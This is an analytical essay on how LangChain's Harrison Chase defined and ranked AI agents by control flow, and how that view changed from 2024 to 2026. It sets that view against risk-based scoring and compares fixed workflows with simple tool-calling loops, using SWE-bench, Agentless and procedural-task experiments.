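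Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, gave each system four scores: autonomy, efficacy, goal complexity and generality. Efficacy is the one that deals most directly with stakes. It combines how much an agent can change its environment with how consequential that environment is. Number the amount of impact *i* from 1 (constrained) to 3 (comprehensive). Then number the environment *e* as 1 if it is simulated, 2 if the agent affects the outside world only through people, and 3 if it acts on the physical world directly. Their efficacy score is then

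*E* = *i* + *e* − 1,

except that a system that can only observe gets 0. AlphaGo, the program that plays the board game Go, has the same autonomy score as Claude 3.5 Sonnet with tools, 3 out of 5. But AlphaGo's efficacy score is 1 and Claude's is 3, because nothing AlphaGo does reaches beyond the game.

### When control flow and stakes diverge

Chase's scale places a router near the bottom and a self-modifying agent at the top, even when the router loses more money. Suppose the shop's router can pay refunds automatically. If it handles 1,000 emails a day and wrongly sends 1% of them down the refund branch, at an average of $80 each, the shop loses $800 a day. A self-modifying agent in a sealed test environment with imaginary customers and money could fail at every task and fill its library with broken tools without paying out any real money.

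The risk researchers give several reasons to take this objection seriously. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel contrast a financial adviser program that can only recommend trades with one that can make trades worth millions of dollars. Feng and colleagues think that carefully developing agents at the highest level of their scale may be justified in a sealed environment. Mitchell and colleagues warn that an agent connected to a bank account could drain it. This danger comes from the connection and can arise well below the top level of their scale. They also recall a false alarm in 1980, when computers indicated that over 2,000 Soviet missiles were heading for North America. People discovered the error by cross-checking other warning systems. Those computers ran no LLM, so a scale of LLM control would rank them at the bottom.

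For Anthropic's 2026 study of actual use, researchers had Claude rate 998,481 tool calls from 1 to 10, once for risk and once for autonomy, and averaged the scores for groups of similar actions. Moving containers of metallic sodium and other reactive chemicals in a laboratory scored 4.8 for risk and 2.9 for autonomy. Routine checks on whether computer systems were working scored 1.1 for risk and 8.0 for autonomy. The study doesn't test Chase's levels directly, because some of the actions may have been simulated and "autonomy" meant acting independently of explicit human instructions. Still, the results suggest that autonomy alone is a poor guide to how much harm a mistake would do.

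Efficacy scores don't fully solve the problem either. Sending money is hard to classify, because it is not a physical action but needn't pass through a person. If it counts as physical, a router with constrained impact scores 3, the same as an agent with complete control of a simulation. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel regard the scores as rough guides and suggest that accounting for speed, scale and reversibility might improve them.

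The best defense of Chase's scale is that he offered it, in a June 2024 post on LangChain's blog, as a guide to engineering. The needs he listed are much the same whether a system handles money or plays Minecraft. The payment router needs a spending limit, but it doesn't need software for steering a long run. Control flow is a sensible thing to measure for those engineering decisions.

This defense holds only when people use the scale for engineering. Chase compared his levels to those for self-driving cars, which regulators also use to judge safety, so readers could easily take a low level to mean a low risk. Developers need a separate measure of risk, and OpenAI's guide supplies one outside its definition of an agent. It advises them to rate each tool as low, medium or high risk based on whether it can change data, whether its effects can be reversed, what account permissions it needs and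 how much money is at stake. When a tool is rated high risk, the program can pause for further checks or bring in a person.

### LangChain's 2026 rewrite

On July 31, 2026, Ou published LangChain's new answer to the question in Chase's first post. She kept the control-flow definition, the spectrum, the six levels and the comparison with self-driving cars. She also presented Anthropic's definition as a complement to LangChain's, but the two conflict over the router, which Ou puts at the low end of the agent spectrum and Anthropic classes as a workflow. Later in the post she describes an agent as an LLM running in a loop, which would also exclude the router.

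Ou's larger change is to add memory, permissions and safe execution to Chase's 2024 list of what agents need. She recommends sandboxes to isolate the code an agent writes and access controls to limit what the agent can do, and LangChain sells products for both.

Ou writes that these needs grow with the amount of control the model has. That is reasonable for sandboxes, since a system that writes code needs somewhere safe to run it. It is less convincing for permissions, because a router that can pay refunds needs a spending limit however little else it decides. Her advice on approval avoids this problem because it depends on the action rather than the model's level of control. She recommends that the system pause before sensitive or irreversible actions so that a person can approve, edit or reject them. This rule would apply to the refund router as well as to a self-modifying agent.

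## Fixed steps or a simple loop, 2024 to 2026

In 2024 Chase advised developers to build in the middle of his spectrum, between fixed chains and autonomous agents. He told Sequoia Capital that autonomous agents were simple to build and made good prototypes, but that LangChain saw them "going off the rails a lot". Its users wanted something more constrained than these agents but more flexible than a chain. The middle is also the hardest place to build, according to Sequoia Capital's *“Goldilocks” Agents and the Power of Custom Cognitive Architectures*. A bare loop takes very little code, while a design in the middle has to control the overall flow but leave many of the choices within it to a model.

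### Planning in code

In *Planning for Agents*, Chase (2024) explained this advice. LLMs struggled to plan over many steps because they had to consider a long-term goal while choosing an immediate action. The result of each action also lengthened the prompt, which could distract the model. He suggested first checking that the prompt contained all the information the model needed, and then trying a different cognitive architecture.

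Some architectures are general-purpose. In "plan and solve", the model writes a plan before acting on it, and in Reflexion it looks back over a finished task to check its work. Chase thought these were often too general for production use. He preferred architectures built for one kind of task, such as AlphaCodium, a system for writing code. AlphaCodium writes tests, then a solution, then more tests to improve the solution. Its developers planned these steps themselves and fixed the order in code, because a model might ignore or misunderstand the same plan in a prompt. Chase didn't compare AlphaCodium with a loop running the same model, so the example illustrates his advice without testing it.

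### The 2024 forecasts

Sequoia's hosts asked whether such hand-built designs were only a stopgap. In the interview and the July post, Chase made three forecasts:

- **Generic planning:** Models would absorb general-purpose planning and reflection, so complicated but generic architectures would probably disappear.
- **The bare loop:** Even with better models, a plain loop would not be the best design. If one step should always follow another, it is more efficient to put them in order in code, and a business can then be sure that the order will hold.
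- **Task-specific architectures:** These would remain, because no general model would contain a particular company's way of working. In the July post, Chase went further and wrote that anyone building a task-specific agent would need a custom architecture.

### Chase's revisions, 2025 to 2026

By April 2025 Chase had come to think that a simple loop would be enough for some applications, but probably only where a company had trained the model on plenty of data from the same kind of task. OpenAI's Deep Research, which writes research reports, was one example. Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex CLI, two coding agents, also used simple loops, and Chase was willing to bet that their models had been trained on many coding tasks. He thought most business tasks were too distinctive for this approach. Airbnb and Klarna, for instance, handle customer support in different ways. He expected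 most production systems to combine workflows and agents.

He also described a trade-off between agency and predictability. More agentic systems are harder to predict, and some businesses need predictability to satisfy regulators or keep users' trust. Chase noted that predictability and reliability are closely related but not the same. For example, a program that sends every customer the same form letter is completely predictable, but it is unreliable because the letter is often the wrong response.

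Three months later, Chase (2025), in *Deep Agents*, called the tool-calling loop the dominant design. A naive version was "shallow", meaning that it failed at long and complex tasks. Claude Code, Deep Research and a general-purpose agent called Manus had overcome this by adding four things to the loop:

- **A detailed prompt**, with long instructions for using the tools and examples of how to behave.
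- **A planning tool.** Claude Code's is a to-do list that performs no action. Writing the list just helps keep the model on track.
- **Subagents**, which are separate loops that each take on part of the task. They return only their final result, so their intermediate steps don't fill up the main agent's prompt.
- **A file system**, where the agents can keep notes and share work.

These four additions help the model organize its own work without setting the order of the steps, so the LLM still decides the control flow. Chase built a software package around them, and LangChain developed it into a product called Deep Agents.

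In January 2026, in Sequoia Capital's *Context Engineering Our Way to Long-Horizon Agents*, Chase said that long-running loops were finally starting to work, and he credited both better models and better software around them. He thought the loops were most useful for producing a first draft for a person to check, such as a code change or a research report. The structure that developers used to build into a LangGraph graph for a particular task was moving into the tools and instructions. He said the task was as complex as before, but developers now described it in natural language.

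For the shoe shop, the older approach might be a graph in which the refund step can only follow an order lookup. In the newer approach, the developer instructs the model to look up the order first, but the model might not comply. The developer can also put the rule in the refund tool, so that it only issues a refund after a successful lookup. That gives the same guarantee as the graph and lets the model arrange the other steps. Chase's 2024 argument from reliability is therefore a good reason to enforce some rules in code, but a weaker reason to fix the whole sequence.

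Chase still saw a use for graphs. In July 2026, after "graph engineering" became a fashionable phrase on X, Runkle and Chase's *3 Years of Graph Engineering with LangGraph* recommended graphs for work with a predictable structure, such as a compliance process that requires approval before any outside action. It recommended a loop for open-ended research. LangChain had built its own early research agents as fixed workflows and later switched to a loop. GPT Researcher, which Chase had used in 2023 as an example of a useful complex chain, had made the same switch.

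Runkle and Chase also argued that loops are simple graphs. This is true, since a loop can be drawn as a graph with an arrow leading back to an earlier step, but it doesn't help a developer decide how many arrows to fix in advance and how many choices to leave to the LLM. Their more useful point was that one node of a graph can now contain a whole agent. LangChain's documentation system, for example, uses ordinary code to handle Slack messages, single LLM calls to classify requests and combine results, and full agents for the more open-ended work on the documentation.

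### From "cognitive architecture" to "harness"

Over the same period, "harness" largely replaced "cognitive architecture" in Chase's writing. A harness is the software around the model in a tool-calling loop, such as its prompts, tools, file access and memory handling. Chase (2025) applied the word to Deep Agents that October in *Agent Frameworks, Runtimes, and Harnesses*, and noted that he hadn't coined it. He now described LangGraph mainly as a runtime, software that keeps agents running in production. In *On Agent Frameworks and Agent Observability*, Chase (2026) presented the harness as the third generation of LangChain's software, after chains and graphs. He wrote that harnesses now worked because developers could leave more decisions to the LLM.

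Chase came closest to his older term in July 2026, when *What does it mean to "own your intelligence"?* (Chase, 2026) defined the harness as the orchestration logic that turns a model's outputs into actions, including routing, tool use and workflow steps. He wrote that the harness contains much of a company's specific behavior. But in August, *Why managed agents are the next big thing in agent building* (Chase, 2026) listed a company's business logic, meaning its context, tools and instructions, as separate from the harness. Many of the shop's refund rules are therefore part of the harness under the July definition but not under the August one.

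The August version is closer to how Chase expected people to use harnesses. In 2024 he wanted developers to design a cognitive architecture for each application. Many applications can share a harness, and he predicted in the January interview that most people wouldn't build their own. This also suited LangChain, which was launching a paid service to run Deep Agents for its customers. Runkle and Chase still used the phrase "cognitive architecture", in quotation marks, for the knowledge of a task that a developer builds into a graph.

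### Agentless and mini-SWE-agent

Chase explained the change to VentureBeat in March 2026, saying that models had been "below the threshold of usefulness" for loops, so developers had worked around this with graphs and chains. Software repair is a good test of this explanation because researchers have tried both kinds of design on it.

The usual test is SWE-bench, a set of 2,294 real problem reports from 12 Python projects. The system has to change the project's code, and hidden tests check whether the change works. In March 2024, SWE-agent, which lets an LLM explore and edit the code in a loop, solved 12.47% of the full set, according to the SWE-bench team.

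Xia, Deng and colleagues (2024), in *Agentless*, asked whether software repair needed an agent at all. Their pipeline, also called Agentless, always goes through the same stages:

1. The LLM reads the problem report and a list of the project's files, and names the files most likely to need changes. A text search adds others.
2. The LLM narrows these down to particular functions and then to the places to edit. It makes this last choice four times.
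3. For each of the four sets of places, the LLM writes ten possible fixes, or 40 in all.
4. The LLM writes tests meant to reproduce the problem, and the program runs them and selects one.
5. The program filters the fixes with this test and the project's existing tests, then submits the most common fix that remains.

With GPT-4o, Agentless solved 96 of the 300 tasks in SWE-bench Lite, a smaller version of SWE-bench, at an average cost of $0.70 per task. SWE-agent solved 69 with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, at $1.62. The best open-source agent, AutoCodeRover-v2, solved 92 with GPT-4o, so Agentless's lead over agents using the same model was small. Some closed-source commercial systems did better, and the best solved 129. Agentless also relied on checking its fixes. When Xia and colleagues removed both kinds of test and submitted the most common fix, it solved only 77 tasks.

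A year later the SWE-bench team released mini-SWE-agent, a loop in about 100 lines of Python. The model's only tool is a command line, and it decides for itself what to read, change and test. According to the SWE-bench page for these tests, the team wanted a simple and equal setting for comparing models. In July 2025 the loop scored 65% on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 human-checked tasks. In Vals AI's *SWE-bench Verified* (2026), Claude Opus 5 had reached 97.0% with the loop by September 2026, at $1.29 a task, and DeepSeek V4 Pro had reached 96.4% at $0.10 a task.

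The 32% and 97% scores come from models two years apart and from different test sets, so the difference between them doesn't measure the advantage of a loop over a pipeline. Xia and colleagues found that 10% of the problem reports in Lite lacked critical information and 5% contained misleading solutions, while 4.3% included the exact fix. Verified was meant to exclude poorly described tasks, so the same system might well score higher on it. Running Agentless and mini-SWE-agent on the same tasks with the same current model would be a better comparison.

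The results do show how much the model matters. In the same minimal loop, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 54.4%, more than 40 points below Claude Opus 5. Vals AI also ran two models in commercial coding harnesses, which are more elaborate loops:

| Model | Harness | Tasks solved | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | mini-SWE-agent | 88.6% | $1.92 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Claude Code | 85.8% | $0.67 |
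| GPT-5.5 | mini-SWE-agent | 82.6% | $1.36 |
| GPT-5.5 | Codex | 76.4% | $0.65 |
| GPT-5.5 | Factory | 76.2% | $1.13 |

The minimal loop solved more tasks with both models, but Claude Code and Codex cost at most half as much, so a company with thousands of repairs to make might prefer them.

Other evidence suggests that a loop's surroundings still matter. Epoch AI reports in *SWE-bench Verified* that scores rose significantly in February 2026, after it improved its loop, test environment and token limits together. *Harness Engineering* (2026), a study of the source code of eleven coding agents, proposes an untested hypothesis that might reconcile these results, which is that adding complexity to a harness brings diminishing gains. SWE-bench Verified is no longer much help on this question, because the top scores are so close together that Vals AI has retired it, and Epoch AI estimates that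 5% to 10% of the tasks contain errors.

### Procedures in code or in the prompt

Software repair varies from one problem to the next, so it favors a system that can change course. Fixed steps can still work better for the many business tasks that follow a set procedure. *Learning to Construct Practical Agentic Systems* (Kumar, Lei and colleagues, 2026) compares hand-built workflows with ReAct loops on 19 tasks in areas such as finance, health and planning. Both used the same tools and the same model, DeepSeek-V3.1. The workflows scored 0.64 on average and cost $0.70 per 100 examples, while the loops scored 0.56 and cost $1.66.

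The workflows did better on 12 tasks and the loops on seven. On questions about financial reports, the workflow scored 0.75 and the loop 0.32. But in customer service for a simulated shop, the task most like the shoe shop's, the loop scored slightly higher, 0.56 to 0.52.

The comparison also favored the workflows because Kumar and colleagues had built their knowledge of each task into them but gave the loop only a default prompt. When they wrote better prompts for a single LLM call without tools, its average score rose from 0.47 to 0.56, largely because some of the new prompts described a procedure to follow. Similar prompts might have improved the loop too.

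*In-Context Prompting Obsoletes Agent Orchestration for Procedural Tasks* (Dennis, Diamond and colleagues, 2026) did give the model the whole procedure in one of the two designs it compared. In that design, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the full procedure in its prompt and kept track of its own place. In the other, LangGraph gave the model the instructions for the current step and made a separate LLM call whenever the procedure branched. In each design, the model held 200 simulated conversations with customers on each of three subjects: travel bookings, Zoom problems and insurance claims.

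| Subject | Failures with LangGraph | Failures with the full procedure in the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Travel booking | 24% | 11.5% |
| Zoom support | 9% | 0.5% |
| Insurance claims | 17% | 5% |

Putting the procedure in the prompt cost 1.3 to 1.4 times as much, because the model had to read all of it on every turn. Claude also graded the conversations and might have favored its own freer style. When Dennis and colleagues had GPT-4.1 regrade them, the prompt design's advantage in naturalness almost vanished, but the design still scored higher on task completion, accuracy and consistency.

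This experiment tests only one way of using LangGraph. A developer could include the whole procedure at every step of a graph and still let code control the order. The grades also describe each conversation as a whole, so they don't measure how often the model skipped a mandatory step. An insurer might accept more clumsy conversations to guarantee that nobody receives money before a coverage check.

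Fixed steps don't always save money either. In *Designing Collaborative AI-Driven Workflows for Scientific Software Engineering* (2026), a loop translated scientific code for about 40% of the cost of a multi-agent workflow, in about the same time per file. The comparison covers only fourteen runs, three of which used the workflow. Cost depends largely on how much text the models read and write, and a workflow can increase or reduce that amount.

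### How the forecasts turned out

Chase's forecast about generic planning came true. Mini-SWE-agent has no separate stage for planning or reflection, yet the best models solve nearly all of SWE-bench Verified with it. Newer harnesses include to-do lists, but the model writes the items.

It is still unclear whether the forecast about the bare loop was right. It looks wrong for software repair, where a minimal loop outscored more elaborate ones, and LangChain's own switch suggests it was wrong for open-ended research. But Chase was thinking especially of businesses with set procedures, and the two most relevant experiments had conflicting results. In both, the losing design was also at a disadvantage. The loop Kumar and colleagues tested had no procedure to follow, and the LangGraph system Dennis and colleagues tested gave the model no overview. A fairer test would give both designs the full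 procedure, the same tools and a current model.

The evidence also doesn't settle whether Chase was right in April 2025 that a loop is enough mainly for tasks similar to a model's training. The success of coding agents fits his view. The insurance result counts somewhat against it, since the model followed a 55-step procedure from a prompt, but outsiders can't easily tell how much similar material the model had trained on. Chase has kept a milder version of the view. In Sequoia Capital's *Owning Your Intelligence Starts With the Harness*, he advises more customization the further a task is from what the model has learned.

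Chase correctly forecast in 2025 that task-specific architectures would remain. Kumar and colleagues cite research that found that systems in actual use usually follow a hand-coded workflow. That finding doesn't settle his other 2025 forecast, that most systems would combine workflows and agents. His stronger claim from July 2024, that every task-specific agent would need a custom architecture, has not held up. He later said that developers can often put the task-specific parts into the tools and instructions of a ready-made harness.

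People may not need to write the remaining architectures themselves. Kumar and colleagues also had Gemini 3.1 Pro write and revise workflows. On eight tasks, its best set averaged 0.76, compared with 0.55 for the handmade ones. The 0.76 overstates how well this works, because they picked the best of several rounds using the same data they report, and some of the tasks turned out not to need an LLM. Still, the result adds a third option to the two Chase offered in 2024, which were to have engineers plan in code or to have a model plan as it goes. A model can also plan in advance by writing a program with fixed steps.
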